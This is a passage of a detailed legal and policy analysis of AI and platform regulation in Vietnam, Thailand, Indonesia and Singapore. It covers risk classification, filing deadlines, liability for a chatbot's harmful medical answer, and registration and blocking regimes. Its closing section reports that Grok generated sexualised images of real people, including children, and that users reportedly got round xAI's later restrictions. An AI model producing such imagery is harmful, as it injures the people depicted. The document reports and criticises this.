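A Hanoi bank uses the same model to read loan applications, score borrowers and approve or reject them. The system is high-risk if its decision is final, no credit officer independently approves it, and the loan reaches an amount set by the State Bank of Vietnam. The bank must then assess the system's conformity and notify the ministry. If a credit officer approves each loan, the system is not on the high-risk list. It may be low-risk, because under Decree 142 some systems that do not deal directly with the public are not medium-risk.

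The developer is not the provider in either case. Viet An Law warns companies that integrating OpenAI, Claude or Gemini through an API can raise a system's risk level and require a new classification. If the bank has adapted a finished product that the developer sells under its own name, the two must work together on the reclassification.

Liability also falls first on the bank. If a high-risk system causes damage even though everyone followed the rules, the deployer must compensate the injured person, and can recover the money from the provider or developer if they have agreed to repay it. A small bank may have to accept the developer's standard terms, while a large one could insist on a repayment clause. The developer's exposure under this rule therefore depends mostly on bargaining power, though a developer at fault could face other claims under civil law.

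### Deadlines, penalties and the portal

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 March 2026 | The AI law takes effect |
| 1 May 2026 | Decree 142 takes effect |
| 30 June 2026 | Deadline for operators of existing systems to file a transition notice |
| 15 August 2026 | The high-risk list takes effect |
| 28 August 2026 | The notification portal opens |
| 1 March 2027 | Deadline for existing systems outside health, education and finance |
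| 1 September 2027 | Deadline for existing systems in health, education and finance |

A system counts as "existing" if it was in operation before 15 August 2026 for systems on the high-risk list, or before 1 March 2026 for other systems. A chatbot launched after the March date has no transition period, so its provider must classify it and notify the ministry before launch.

Decision 33 also gives listed systems launched within six months after 15 August 2026 until 1 March 2027 to comply, whatever their sector. A bank's loan-approval system that began operating on 1 August 2026 has until September 2027, while an identical one that began a month later has only until March 2027. During the transition, the ministry can suspend any system that poses a risk of serious damage.

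*Cổng thông tin một cửa về trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2026), in the government's online newspaper Báo Điện tử Chính phủ, announced that the portal had opened. Companies can now use it to report classifications and incidents, register systems and apply for controlled testing. But it opened almost two months after the deadline for transition notices, which companies were supposed to file through it. In early June, Tilleke & Gibbins found that the government had announced no formal alternative. A developer that missed the June deadline for this reason has a good excuse, but now that the portal is open, the excuse weakens the longer the developer waits to file.

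The law provides for administrative fines and criminal liability, but leaves the details of the fines to the government. VCI Legal's list of the chapters in Decree 142 does not include one on penalties. As of early December 2026, the government appears to have issued no schedule of fines for failing to classify a system, notify the ministry or report an incident.

Two recent decrees resemble such a schedule but are not one. Decree 401, on the digital technology industry, sets a maximum fine of VND 200 million (about US$7,500) for organisations. It applies from 22 December 2026, according to Báo Văn Hóa's *Vi phạm trong lĩnh vực công nghiệp công nghệ số* (2026). The offences described in Báo Điện tử Chính phủ's *Vi phạm hành chính trong lĩnh vực công nghiệp công nghệ số* (2026) include failing to supply data to an industry database and deliberately obstructing lawful technology work, but not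 breaching the AI law's filing rules. The AI law had already replaced the AI provisions of the digital technology industry law.

Decree 415, from November, covers science and technology, including violations during controlled testing. Báo Đầu Tư's *Thử nghiệm công nghệ mới gây hậu quả nghiêm trọng* (2026) reports fines of up to VND 100 million for tests of new technology that have serious consequences. Since the AI law's testing scheme follows the general rules on science and technology, the decree may apply to companies that test AI systems under that scheme. It would not apply to a developer that launches a chatbot without filing.

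For now, a developer that ignores the AI law risks suspension more than a fine. Officials can suspend a system that its provider has misclassified, and can demand that a provider suspend or recall a system after a serious incident. A developer that misuses personal data also faces fines that have been in force since August.

### National infrastructure and Vietnamese-language models

Article 16 could affect frontier developers more than the filing rules do. It requires important AI applications in essential sectors to run on national AI infrastructure. The Prime Minister is responsible for listing those applications, and the requirement has no practical effect without that list, which is separate from Decision 33.

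If the list included a system that helps public hospitals decide which patients to treat first, a hospital could not use a frontier model that runs only in Oregon. The developer would have to either lose the customer or install the model on approved infrastructure in Vietnam, trusting someone else's data centre with its parameters. An open-weight model would have an advantage, because the hospital's supplier could download it and run it locally. Several leading Chinese laboratories release such models, so a rule meant to increase Vietnam's control could also increase its use of Chinese technology.

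The rule may be less strict than it looks. National AI infrastructure includes both state facilities and those that private companies invest in, provided they meet the required standards. The law does not expressly exclude foreign cloud companies' data centres in Vietnam, and if the government let them join, a developer could serve the hospital through one of them.

The state also intends to develop alternatives to foreign models. The law commits it to invest in general-purpose models and in language models for Vietnamese and ethnic minority languages. Start-ups and research groups can receive vouchers for computing power, shared data and these models, and a national fund will support AI infrastructure and companies. Vietnamese generative AI systems can enter the controlled testing scheme, with legal protection during the tests, according to Viet Nam News' *Domestic AI allowed to undergo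 testing in legal sandbox* (2026). The national strategy announced in August aims for about US$5 billion in exports of AI products and services by 2030, according to Viet Nam News' *National Strategy on Artificial Intelligence announced* (2026).

A state-backed Vietnamese model could take business from the best frontier model without matching it. It could be good enough to answer questions about residence permits, cost less, and already run on government-approved infrastructure. A foreign developer would keep its advantage in harder work, such as programming or scientific research, where customers would pay more for a better model.

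The same programme could help foreign developers. The law provides for a national AI database with open, conditionally open and commercial data. The Prime Minister is also to list datasets for AI development, giving priority to Vietnamese culture, languages, health and other fields. Article 20 encourages organisations to train on the national database, and does not limit this to Vietnamese organisations. If the government sold the Californian developer a licence to a large collection of Vietnamese text, the developer could improve its model's Vietnamese without relying on the country's narrow copyright exception.

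## Thailand's draft AI Act and Indonesia's planned regulation

Thailand's draft AI Act would go further than Vietnam's law in two ways that matter to the Californian developer. The developer could owe compensation for harm even if it had been careful, and the government could require a licence before some AI systems launch. Indonesia's planned regulation is mostly a programme for getting ministries to use AI. As of early December 2026, neither appears to be in force.

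### Whom the Thai draft covers

The Electronic Transactions Development Agency (ETDA) opened the consultation on 9 July 2026, ten days after a committee chaired by the digital minister reviewed the draft's core structure, according to *Governance Meets Reality* (Tanaset, 2026). The draft covers acts that affect people in Thailand, even if they take place abroad, so it would apply to the Californian developer from its first Thai subscriber. It exempts research before release, personal use, and university research that an ethics committee has approved. The government could add exemptions by royal decree, without a new Act.

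The draft puts duties on developers and platform providers but defines neither term, as BSA, the software trade association, pointed out in its submission to ETDA (BSA, 2026). This hardly matters for the Californian company's own chatbot, because the company both develops and provides it. It matters more when a Bangkok bank builds an assistant on the company's model, since either of them could count as the assistant's developer. BSA proposes defining a developer as whoever designs, codes or produces an AI system, which could well include the bank.

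The draft appears to put no separate duties on general-purpose models. Tilleke & Gibbins describes none in its summary, and BSA, whose members include OpenAI, objected to none in its section-by-section comments on the draft. BSA mentions such models only to argue that their makers should not be held responsible for uses they could not foresee. Thailand would therefore share Vietnam's main gap, the lack of any duty to test new models for dangerous abilities. But Vietnam expressly leaves most models outside its risk classification, while the Thai draft may include them, because it defines an AI system as a computer system that can produce outputs such as predictions or content. That definition seems to cover a hosted model that responds to requests through an API.

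### The four categories

Baker McKenzie (2026) divides the systems that the draft regulates into four groups. A system can belong to more than one of them.

| Category | What it contains | What companies must do | What the government would decide later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Subliminal manipulation of behaviour; unfair large-scale discrimination based on irrelevant data | Not deploy it | Further prohibited practices, which a national AI committee could add by announcement |
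| High-risk | Systems affecting national security, health, the environment, energy, communications, transport or public utilities | Providers: make the system fit for purpose, fair, transparent and subject to human control. Deployers: manage risks, assign capable overseers and keep logs for six months | Which systems count, by royal decree; guidelines on 13 areas of risk |
| Licensed | Systems that a decree names | Notify the regulator, register or obtain a licence before deployment | Which systems count, and which of the three steps each needs |
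| Subject to transparency duties | Deepfakes, chatbots and generative AI | Developers: put machine-readable marks on images, audio and video. Publishers: disclose AI content on sensitive subjects such as elections and medicines | Technical standards for the marks |

Under Thailand's draft, a decree can name a system as high-risk only if the agency supervising that field considers it necessary. BSA fears that regulators will treat the same capability differently, and that low-risk software will become high-risk merely because a hospital or power company uses it. It wants one central list of specific uses, such as decisions on hiring, credit or housing. BSA's proposal is stricter than the draft on credit, because the draft's list of fields doesn't include banking. A system that approves loans, which Vietnam can treat as high-risk, might therefore not be high-risk in Thailand.

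Developers can't tell from the current draft which of their products would carry the heavier duties. Tun-atiruj (2026), in *Thailand draft AI bill blends EU-inspired framework with Thai regulatory approach*, found that the draft also leaves many key obligations to future decrees and guidance. The chapters on risk, supervision and serious incidents would take effect 180 days after publication. BSA warns that this period could end before companies know what the rules require, and asks for 12 to 18 months from the date of each implementing measure. The 180-day period is less alarming than BSA suggests, since no system is high-risk until a decree names it. The danger is that a decree could be issued in the second year and take effect immediately.

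### Banks, hospitals and ministries as customers

The draft would give the committee two powers over companies that supply AI to government agencies or operators of critical infrastructure. Thailand's cybersecurity law lists eight critical infrastructure sectors, including banking and public health, so these powers would apply to companies supplying many of the customers a frontier developer would most want.

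Sections 48 and 49 would let the committee prescribe contract terms on seven subjects, including transfers of data abroad, security and what happens when a contract ends. These terms would be part of a contract even if the parties had left them out. BSA objects that a supplier could be bound by clauses it had never seen when it negotiated. It contrasts this with the European Union's model clauses for AI procurement, which public buyers can adapt or ignore.

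Section 50 would let the committee require AI systems used in certain services to process data inside Thailand, to protect "data of national importance", a term the draft does not define. If the committee applied this to banks' customer assistants, the Californian developer would have to run its model in a Thai data centre or lose the Bangkok bank as a customer.

The bank could instead use ThaiLLM, a language model that Thai public agencies released in April 2026 and that runs on a Thai supercomputer. According to Tanaset, it comes in versions of 8 billion and 30 billion parameters and works with OpenAI's programming tools, so a bank that had built on OpenAI's models could switch without rewriting much software. Models of that size are far weaker than the best frontier models, but may be good enough to answer questions about opening hours and card fees.

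BSA argues that data localisation weakens security, because tools that detect cyberattacks depend on signs of attack gathered from customers around the world. This is a good argument for exempting security software, but not for letting an AI assistant send patients' records abroad to summarise them.

### Suspension, blocking and sandboxes

Tanaset writes that ETDA could suspend a service or block a system outright. Tilleke & Gibbins describes a slower procedure, in which the regulator would first order the company to correct the problem. With the minister's approval, the regulator could then ask a court to suspend the service temporarily or order a recall. If the company still did not comply, the regulator could ask the court to order internet providers to block the system in Thailand. BSA's account supports this version, since it also describes court-ordered suspension and recall.

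The court's role protects developers from hasty decisions by officials but also slows the response to dangerous products. Administrative fines would range from 1 million to 5 million baht.

The draft would also create a sandbox for testing AI in regulated sectors and a scheme for sharing data through a public institute. Companies that follow recognised good practice could have an advantage in applying for government investment incentives. The sandbox would mostly help a Thai bank or hospital that needs its regulator's permission to try something new. The Californian developer can already test its models at home, and would gain more if the sandbox also limited liability for harm during a trial, because the draft's liability rule is strict.

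### The Thai draft since August

After the consultation, ETDA is to review the comments, consult other agencies and revise the draft. The digital ministry would then submit it to the Cabinet, and Parliament would debate it. Rajah & Tann Asia's *Thailand's Proposed AI Law* (2026) puts the time to enactment and entry into force at six to 24 months. The Act would therefore apply from early 2027 at the earliest, and possibly not until the second half of 2028.

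In September a board member of Thailand's securities regulator argued that the country should not hurry and should use its existing laws first, for example against voice-cloning scams and hiring discrimination, according to Post Today's *พชร เสนอ 4 ทางกำกับ AI* (2026). He preferred Singapore's practical guidelines to a strict European-style law.

The Cabinet had probably not approved the AI Act by 20 October, when it reviewed the progress of 39 bills it had already approved. Bangkokbiznews' *ครม.รับทราบสถานะ ‘ร่างกฎหมาย‘ 39 ฉบับ ดันผ่านสภาแก้ปัญหาเศรษฐกิจ* (2026) lists the seven that had not yet reached Parliament, and the AI Act is not among them. The article names only some of the other 32, but the AI Act was still in consultation in August and is very unlikely to have reached Parliament by October. On 18 November Post Today reported that ETDA was still pushing for the law and planned to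 set up a governance sandbox.

### Indonesia's programme for using AI

Indonesia has drafted a roadmap for 2026 to 2029 and a set of ethics rules, which officials sometimes describe as a single presidential regulation. The roadmap sets out how ministries and regional governments should adopt AI, especially in the president's priority programmes, according to a draft that Reuters saw (*Indonesia plans to embed AI in key programmes*, 2026). In the US$15 billion free school meals programme, for example, AI would design regional menus, predict demand for food, monitor kitchen hygiene and look for irregularities. The reasons for the last two uses are clear, since tens of thousands of children suffered food poisoning in 2025 and the programme's head was arrested in June 2026.

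The roadmap is also an industrial policy. It proposes a "sovereign AI fund", managed mainly by the state wealth fund Danantara, and tax or budget incentives for AI researchers. Edwin Hidayat Abdullah, the ministry's director general for the digital ecosystem, said in August that Indonesia did not want to be "only a market". Derwin Suhartono, a professor of AI in Jakarta, told Reuters the country may remain a consumer of foreign products and that the government's plans had so far been rhetoric. The programme would probably increase demand for foreign models, at least at first, because Indonesia lacks the chips and trained people to build comparable ones.

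#### What a foreign developer would have to do

For the Californian company, the ethics rules matter most. In Kurniawan (2026), in *Indonesia's AI rules to target risks from autonomous systems*, Deputy Minister Nezar Patria explained what the government planned:

- AI systems that affect the public should have meaningful human oversight, and their algorithms should be explainable and open to audit.
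- Developers should take account of Indonesia's social and cultural context.
- High-risk systems would need a risk assessment from the design stage, disclosures about the model, notices to users and labels on AI-generated content.
- Health care and financial services would have additional safeguards.

Two of these requirements are difficult for anyone selling a language model. Researchers cannot yet explain in detail why a large model gives a particular answer, so a strict duty to make algorithms explainable would be impossible to meet. A duty to describe the model's training, limits and test results would be manageable, and frontier developers already publish much of this. The duty to assess risk from the design stage is unusual in the region, and it is difficult to meet because a general model has no specific use at that stage. The developer could assess the model's general abilities, but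 if a Jakarta bank built a lending tool on it, only the bank could assess the risks to borrowers.

Nezar justified the rules by pointing to AI agents that start transactions and act on other systems. "Once an agent acts, a mistake is no longer a typo you can edit", he said. CNN Indonesia reported that the ministry was working with the national cyber agency in November to prepare a regulation against attacks by agents.

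The roadmap would also require every strategic investment to include a plan to develop local talent, according to Fitrianggraeni and Putri of the Jakarta law firm Anggraeni and Partners. This would not affect the developer if it only sold subscriptions from California, but if it financed a data centre in Batam, it might have to train Indonesian engineers as part of the deal.

It is unclear what would happen to a company that ignored the ethics rules. Under Indonesian law, a presidential regulation cannot create criminal penalties, and the draft relies heavily on self-assessment. In VOI's *Komdigi Boosts Two AI Presidential Regulations*, Hammam Riza of KORIKA, which brings together AI researchers and companies and took part in the drafting, warned against rushing into sanctions and said he wanted the government to make fuller use of its existing rules. The government can already block online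 services under its platform rules, so it would probably use those rules in a serious conflict with a foreign developer.

#### A late regulation and a later law

The ministry had hoped to begin the legal review of the draft at the end of September 2025, according to ANTARA's *Indonesia's AI regulation set for harmonization in late September* (2025). Ten months later, Nezar said that the ministries had finished reviewing the draft and that it was awaiting the president's approval, according to MLex's *Indonesia to pursue AI law after presidential regulation lays groundwork* (2026). President Prabowo Subianto does not appear to have signed it by early December 2026.

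The government plans to follow the regulation with a full AI law that fits with the laws on personal data, electronic transactions and cybersecurity. Separately, a commission of the House of Representatives proposed an AI bill on 17 November for the 2027 legislative programme, according to *Komisi I DPR Usulkan RUU Kecerdasan Artifisial Masuk Prolegnas 2027* (Putra, 2026). The chair of the House's legislation body said that the bill could join the short-term list only if its required academic study was ready, and would otherwise go on the medium-term list. The commission is still working on bills about cybersecurity and broadcasting, so an AI law before 2028 looks unlikely.

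Dave Laksono, the commission's deputy chair, argued that Indonesia was falling behind neighbours with detailed AI rules, naming Malaysia and Singapore. Singapore, however, has no AI statute.

### Who pays for a harmful answer

Suppose a woman in Chiang Mai asks the Californian developer's chatbot whether she can take a new painkiller with her blood-pressure tablets. The chatbot wrongly tells her the combination is safe, and she spends a week in hospital.

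#### Under the Thai draft

Section 62 would make companies liable for damage whether or not they acted intentionally or negligently. According to Tilleke & Gibbins, the only defences are force majeure, the victim's own act or omission, and compliance with an official order. The developer could not avoid liability by showing that it had tested the chatbot carefully.

She might still have to prove that the developer broke the law. BSA describes the section as covering damage from violations of the Act, so her claim would depend on a decree that does not yet exist. If a decree named chatbots that answer medical questions as high-risk, the developer would have had to make its product fit for purpose and deal with foreseeable risks. A wrong answer about two common drugs would be good evidence that it had not. If no decree covered the chatbot, the developer's remaining duties would mostly concern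 marking and disclosure, and a missing label would not have caused her injury. She would then have to rely on ordinary Thai civil law and prove fault.

This undercuts BSA's complaint that the draft exposes low-risk and high-risk systems to the same unlimited liability. Even if the liability rule is the same for both, a company with a low-risk system has few duties it could breach.

The developer would also argue that she caused the harm by ignoring its notice to consult a doctor. If a court accepted that, any provider could avoid liability by adding a one-sentence notice. A court would more likely ask whether a reasonable user would have trusted an answer that sounded certain.

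If she had used a Bangkok hospital's assistant built on the same model, she could probably claim the whole amount from either the hospital or the developer. She would choose the hospital because it has assets in Thailand, and the hospital could try to recover the money from the developer under their contract. In Vietnam, the deployer of a high-risk system pays first, and the model's supplier shares the cost only if it has agreed to. The Thai rule would therefore give a small hospital more help against a large supplier.

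Collecting money from the developer itself would be easier if its chatbot were high-risk. BSA reads Section 40 as requiring foreign providers of such systems to appoint a coordinator in Thailand "without any limitation of liability". The phrase might mean that the coordinator has to pay, or only that it can commit the developer to pay without limit. BSA wants the phrase deleted. A firm that risked paying for every harmful answer would charge a high fee to act as coordinator, or refuse the role.

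#### Under Indonesian law today

If a man in Jakarta receives the same advice, the planned regulation would give him no clear right to compensation, even if the president signed it. The duties Nezar described concern how companies build and supervise AI. He would have to rely on older laws, and it is uncertain how an Indonesian court would apply them to a chatbot.

Under Article 1365 of the Civil Code, anyone who unlawfully and through their own fault causes a loss must compensate for it. The man would have to prove the fault, which is hard when the evidence is inside a model in Oregon. The Consumer Protection Law of 1999 suits him better because it makes businesses compensate consumers for losses caused by their services unless they prove they were not at fault. The law applies to businesses that operate in Indonesia. Selling subscriptions to Indonesians should be enough to qualify, but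 a developer with no office there could argue that it is not.

The Electronic Information and Transactions Law also makes the operator of an electronic system responsible for running it reliably, unless the operator can prove force majeure or the user's own fault. The Californian developer operates its own chatbot, so this duty would fall on it. If a Jakarta clinic ran the assistant, the clinic would be the obvious defendant, and the man would need separate evidence against the company that supplied the model.

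Even today, an Indonesian consumer may not have to prove that the developer was careless. Unlike the Thai draft, Indonesian law lets a developer defeat the claim by showing that it was careful.

### Arguments over strict liability and licensing

Thai officials have mostly defended binding rules in general terms. Nation Thailand quotes Wisit Wisitsora-at, the digital ministry's permanent secretary, as saying that AI's rapid growth creates problems of ethics, transparency and accountability that need a comprehensive framework. In August ETDA planned to move from writing principles to testing AI in practice. Spring News' *ETDA เปิดวิสัยทัศน์ปี 2570* (2026) lists who is responsible for a system's mistakes as one of the questions this raises.

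AustCham Thailand's *Thailand Resumes Development of AI Regulatory Framework* describes earlier draft principles under which a provider of high-risk AI might be liable if it failed to follow risk-management standards and harm resulted. Those standards defined the duty of care, so a provider that met them had a good defence, which Section 62 removes.

BSA wants the section deleted. It argues that Thai civil law already provides compensation for harm caused by fault, that regulators can order corrections and recalls, and that unlimited liability would discourage Thai companies from using AI. If the section stays, BSA wants each company to be liable only for what it controls, with protection for those that follow recognised standards such as the US government's AI risk management framework.

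The argument about control is persuasive for open-weight models. If someone downloads a model, removes its safeguards and sells it as a medical adviser, the original developer can't see or stop the product. Making the developer pay for the woman's hospital stay would not make anyone safer, and might lead developers to stop releasing weights.

The case against strict liability is weaker for a hosted chatbot, where the developer controls the model and can read the conversation. The woman can't examine the model or find out what the developer knew about its errors on drug interactions. Under strict liability she doesn't have to, and the company best able to prevent the next mistake pays for the harm. Regulators' powers are no substitute, because the fines go to the state and are too small to change a frontier developer's behaviour. BSA offers no evidence of how much investment the rule would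 deter. A cap on damages would address its concern about unlimited liability better than a return to proof of fault.

BSA's objection to open-ended powers also applies to licensing, although BSA does not explicitly object to licensing itself. It wants any prohibited practices set out in a closed list, and the draft has no such list of systems that need a licence. The securities regulator's board member warned that defining AI too broadly would burden harmless systems, while defining it too narrowly would leave dangerous ones outside the law.

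Unlike liability, a licence lets officials refuse a dangerous product before it hurts anyone. That is worth a delay for a system that controls a power grid, but licensing suits general chatbots badly because a regulator would struggle to test each new model in time. Vietnam's portal confirms filings automatically, so if a Thai decree required a new licence for every model, a developer could launch its next chatbot in Vietnam on the day it filed and still be waiting for permission in Thailand.

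## Platform duties and blocking orders

In January 2026, before it had any AI regulation, Indonesia blocked Grok, a chatbot made by the frontier developer xAI, under a 2020 regulation on online services. Malaysia blocked it a day later.

Platform laws require online services to register with the state, remove illegal content by a deadline, check who their users are, or keep children away from harmful material. If a foreign service disobeys, the state can order internet providers to block it. Legislators wrote most of these duties for online shops, social networks and video sites. The duties apply to an AI company if the law defines an online service broadly enough to cover a chatbot, or if the company builds its chatbot into a social network, as xAI did with X.

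### Indonesia's registration regime

Indonesia's Ministerial Regulation 5 of 2020 applies to private "electronic system operators". According to *Foreign Electronic System Operator Registration* (2026), a guide by the law firm Makarim & Taira S., these include anyone whose site or application provides information as text, video or images. A foreign company must register before launch if its system will be used or offered in Indonesia, even if it has no office there.

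A chatbot easily fits this definition, and the communications ministry treats it that way. In November 2025 it notified 25 unregistered operators, including OpenAI for ChatGPT, according to VOI's *Komdigi Sends Letter to 25 Unregistered PSEs in Indonesia*. The owner of a system must register it. If a Jakarta bank builds an assistant on the Californian developer's model, the bank registers the assistant, and the developer registers only its own chatbot.

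On the registration form, a company must state how many Indonesian users it has, the value of their transactions and where it stores its data. It must also guarantee the authorities access to its system and data for supervision and law enforcement, and appoint at least one person living in Indonesia to handle their requests. For a chatbot company, that data includes private conversations, so guaranteeing access is a much heavier commitment than filling in the form.

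Registered companies must remove prohibited content within 24 hours of an order from the ministry, or within four hours if the material is urgent, such as child sexual abuse images, terrorist content or anything likely to threaten public order. These deadlines suit a social network, which can delete a post. A chatbot's answer may exist only in one person's conversation, and the same prompt can produce a similar answer a minute later. To remove the content in practice, the developer would have to add a filter or retrain the model, and retraining can take much longer than a day.

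The regulation also protects operators from liability for what their users post, provided they moderate content, remove prohibited material and give the authorities user information when they need it. Literasi Hukum, an Indonesian legal site, argues that the Grok case complicates this protection because the platform supplied both the tool that made the images and the place to post them. A developer would find it hard to claim that its own model's output is simply user content.

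The ministry enforces registration. In October 2025 it cut off the messaging service Zangi, according to VOI's *Komdigi Breaks Application Access And Zangi Site*. In February 2026 it restricted a login domain of the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit behind Wikipedia, according to RRI's *Following Indonesian Regulations, Wikimedia Finally Enters the PSE Registration* (2026). Wikimedia had completed registration by 30 April, according to Digital Policy Alert. In July the ministry gave 22 more operators, including the hotel group Accor, until the 13th to register or risk being blocked, ANTARA (2026) reported. Three others, including the fitness app Strava, had registered as soon as the ministry notified them.

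#### Children's accounts

Since March 2026, Indonesia has also barred children under 16 from holding accounts on high-risk platforms. The ministry initially named eight social networks, according to the US-ASEAN Business Council's *Indonesia Restricts Minors' Access to High-Risk Digital Platforms* (2026). Other operators assess the risk of their own products.

HBT's *Indonesia's online child safety rules* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes how an operator determines whether the rules cover its product. The operator answers yes-or-no questions about whether children are likely to use the product, and a single yes brings it within the rules. One question is whether children already use a substantially similar product. Almost any general chatbot would meet that test, because children use its competitors. The operator then rates the product as high or low risk on seven aspects, including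 contact with strangers and exposure to pornography.

ChatGPT was among the products whose operators had filed assessments by 9 June, according to Digital Policy Alert. VOI's *Netflix, PUBG to Shopee have reported PP TUNAS self-assessment* (2026) said the ministry had received 175 assessments from 64 operators and was still evaluating them. A chatbot that talks only to its user should rate well on contact with strangers. Its rating on sexual content would depend on its filters, so a developer has a reason to make them stricter for Indonesian teenagers.

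### Whether a chatbot counts elsewhere

#### Vietnam

Vietnam's Decree 147 of 2024 regulates foreign companies that supply public information to people in Vietnam through websites, social networks, search engines and applications. Its main duties apply once a service stores data in Vietnam or regularly receives 100,000 visits a month from there. The company must then give the authorities its contact details and remove illegal content within 24 hours of a request. Social networks must verify each account with a phone number or national identity number before the user can post, and a parent must register the account of a child under 16.

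The Californian developer can argue that a chatbot's answer to one person is not public information. That argument is weaker if the chatbot searches the web, as most now do, because it then works partly as a search engine. If the developer adds a feed where users share generated pictures, it will probably be operating a social network and have to check the identities of users who post.

A frontier AI developer has less room to argue that it falls outside Vietnam's new Law on Cybersecurity, which took effect on 1 July 2026 and covers a much broader range of online services. The law requires companies to verify users when they register accounts, give user information to the cybersecurity police on request and remove illegal content. It also bans unlawful use of AI to fake a person's image or voice. A foreign company that repeatedly refuses to cooperate risks a data localisation order.

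#### Singapore

Singapore amended its Broadcasting Act in 2022 so that its media regulator can order social media services to remove the worst content, such as child sexual abuse material and incitement to terrorism. Because the Act defines social media by interaction between users, it does not cover a chatbot that talks to one person at a time, but it does cover a picture that Grok posts on X.

The Online Criminal Harms Act 2023 applies more broadly. Officials can issue directions to many kinds of online services when they suspect that activity on them furthers a listed crime, such as a scam. If scammers used the developer's chatbot to pose as a bank adviser, officials would have a good case for ordering the company to close the scammers' accounts.

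Singapore's Online Safety (Relief and Accountability) Act, which Parliament passed in November 2025, creates an Online Safety Commission to act on victims' complaints. The government planned to open the Commission in the first half of 2026. It was to cover five harms at first: harassment, stalking, intimate image abuse, child abuse images, and doxxing, which means publishing someone's personal details to hurt them. The Commission can order the person who posted the material or the platform that carries it to act, and can have internet providers block a service that disobeys. Victims can also sue.

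If Grok sexualised a Singaporean woman's photograph on X, she would have a clear remedy against the post. She would have less help if a stranger made the picture in a separate app and kept it, because the Commission would have nothing published to remove. The government has acknowledged that chatbots raise new problems. In March 2026 a minister of state, Rahayu Mahzam, told Parliament that the authorities were studying safeguards for them, according to Singapore Law Watch's *Govt studying need for safeguards to curb harms of online games*. An opposition member had raised the Grok case in the same debate.

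#### Thailand

Thailand's 2022 royal decree on digital platforms, in force since August 2023, requires online platforms that connect businesses, consumers or other users with one another to notify ETDA, the agency also drafting the AI Act. Foreign platforms aimed at Thais must appoint a coordinator in Thailand. The decree excludes platforms that offer only their operator's own goods or services, so it probably doesn't cover the Californian developer's chatbot. If the developer opened a shop where Thai companies sold their own custom chatbots, the decree would be much more likely to cover the shop.

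The Computer Crime Act is broader, since it covers companies that help people communicate by computer or store data for them. That arguably includes a company whose chatbot saves its users' conversations. The Act makes providers liable for knowingly allowing illegal content, but ministerial rules from 2022 excuse those that remove it on time. A 2025 decree on technology crime requires banks, telecoms companies and social media firms to share scam victims' losses if they fail to meet the required standards. The decree does not obviously apply to a company that only supplies a chatbot, even if scammers use the chatbot to write their messages.

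| | Indonesia | Vietnam | Singapore | Thailand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a standalone chatbot count? | Yes, in the ministry's practice | Doubtful under Decree 147; probably under the cybersecurity law | Not as social media; probably under the criminal harms law | Probably not under the platform decree; arguably under the Computer Crime Act |
| Registration | Before launch | Contact details, for services with enough visits | No general duty | Notice to ETDA, for covered platforms |
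| Time to remove content | 24 hours, or 4 if urgent | 24 hours | Set by each order | Varies with the content |
| Who can order a block | The ministry | Ministries | Regulators and ministers | A court, at the ministry's request |

### The blocking of Grok

In late 2025 and early 2026, people on X could give Grok a photograph of a real person and a short instruction, and get back an image of that person undressed or in a sexual pose. DW reported that Grok generated an estimated three million sexualised images in less than two weeks. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) gives an estimate of at least 23,000 images of children. Because Grok worked inside a social network, it could show these images to the victim's friends and colleagues, whereas most chatbots show an image only to the person who asked for it.

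Malaysia's communications regulator acted first. It sent formal notices to X and xAI on 3 and 8 January demanding effective safeguards, according to SoyaCincau's *MCMC* (2026). X's replies on 7 and 9 January relied mainly on user reports of harmful images. The regulator found this inadequate because the risk came from the tool's design. Users can report an image only after someone has made and seen it, and by then the victim has been harmed.

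Indonesia moved from complaint to block faster. The ministry's first review found that Grok lacked adequate controls against making pornographic content from people's photographs (VOI, *Komdigi Speaks Out on the Abuse of AI Grok in X*). On 10 January it blocked Grok and summoned X's representatives (The Jakarta Post, *Govt temporarily blocks access to Grok over sexualized images*, 2026). It acted under Regulation 5 of 2020 (RRI, *Indonesia Stops Grok AI Over Obscene Content*). Malaysia restricted Grok on 11 January, and the Philippines did so later.

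#### What the company changed

xAI first answered journalists' questions with the words "legacy media lies", according to PBS's *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal*. It then announced three changes on 14 and 15 January:

- The Grok account on X would no longer edit images of real people into bikinis, underwear or similar clothing, for any user.
- Only paying subscribers could create or edit images through that account.
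- Grok on X would not generate images of real people in such clothing "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal", in the words that DW quoted.

Limiting the tool to subscribers makes abusers easier to identify but does not stop subscribers from abusing it. TechSpot (2026) noted reports that people could easily bypass the editing restriction. In June, five months later, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation had found explicit AI-generated content still on xAI's platform.

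#### The terms of return

Malaysia restored access to Grok in late January, after nearly two weeks. Its regulator had met X, which confirmed that the safeguards were in place, according to The Vibes' *MCMC lifts Grok access restrictions on X platform*. The regulator said it would keep monitoring the service. When it imposed the restriction, it had also appointed solicitors to begin legal proceedings.

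Indonesia followed on 1 February. VOI's *X Corp Agree to Comply with Indonesian Law* reported that X Corp had committed in writing to improve its service, prevent misuse and comply with Indonesian law. The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia lets Grok resume, lifting ban over sexualised images* (2026) reported that the company described "layered" measures against abuse and that the ministry promised to verify them continuously. Access remained conditional, so the ministry could cut it off again.

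Both countries reopened the service on the company's assurances alone and checked compliance afterwards. That is reasonable for a temporary restriction, because a block that outlasts the danger harms ordinary users. But it leaves regulators dependent on their own monitoring to find remaining problems, and the June report suggests that there were some.

#### What other governments did

Governments with larger markets opened investigations. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened one into X on 12 January, California announced its own two days later, and the European Commission followed on 26 January.

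How a law defines a platform can determine whether it covers a chatbot. In February Ofcom (2026) explained that Britain's Online Safety Act does not cover a chatbot that talks only to its user, does not search the web and cannot produce pornography. Ofcom could investigate the spread of images on X but not the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service. Indonesia did not face this limit because its regulation covers electronic systems in general.

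The slower procedures were still running at the end of the year. By 14 October Ofcom had narrowed its case to X's duties on illegal content and had reached no provisional finding, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). The European investigation was also unresolved in early December, when a new EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect. Vergnolle, a legal scholar, found that X had never mentioned Grok in the three annual risk reports it filed under EU law. She doubts that Europe needs new rules before it enforces its existing ones.

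### How much leverage one market has

Indonesia and Malaysia got xAI, which had dismissed the press, to meet officials and promise compliance within about three weeks. They did so without a court case, a fine or an AI statute that imposed duties on xAI.

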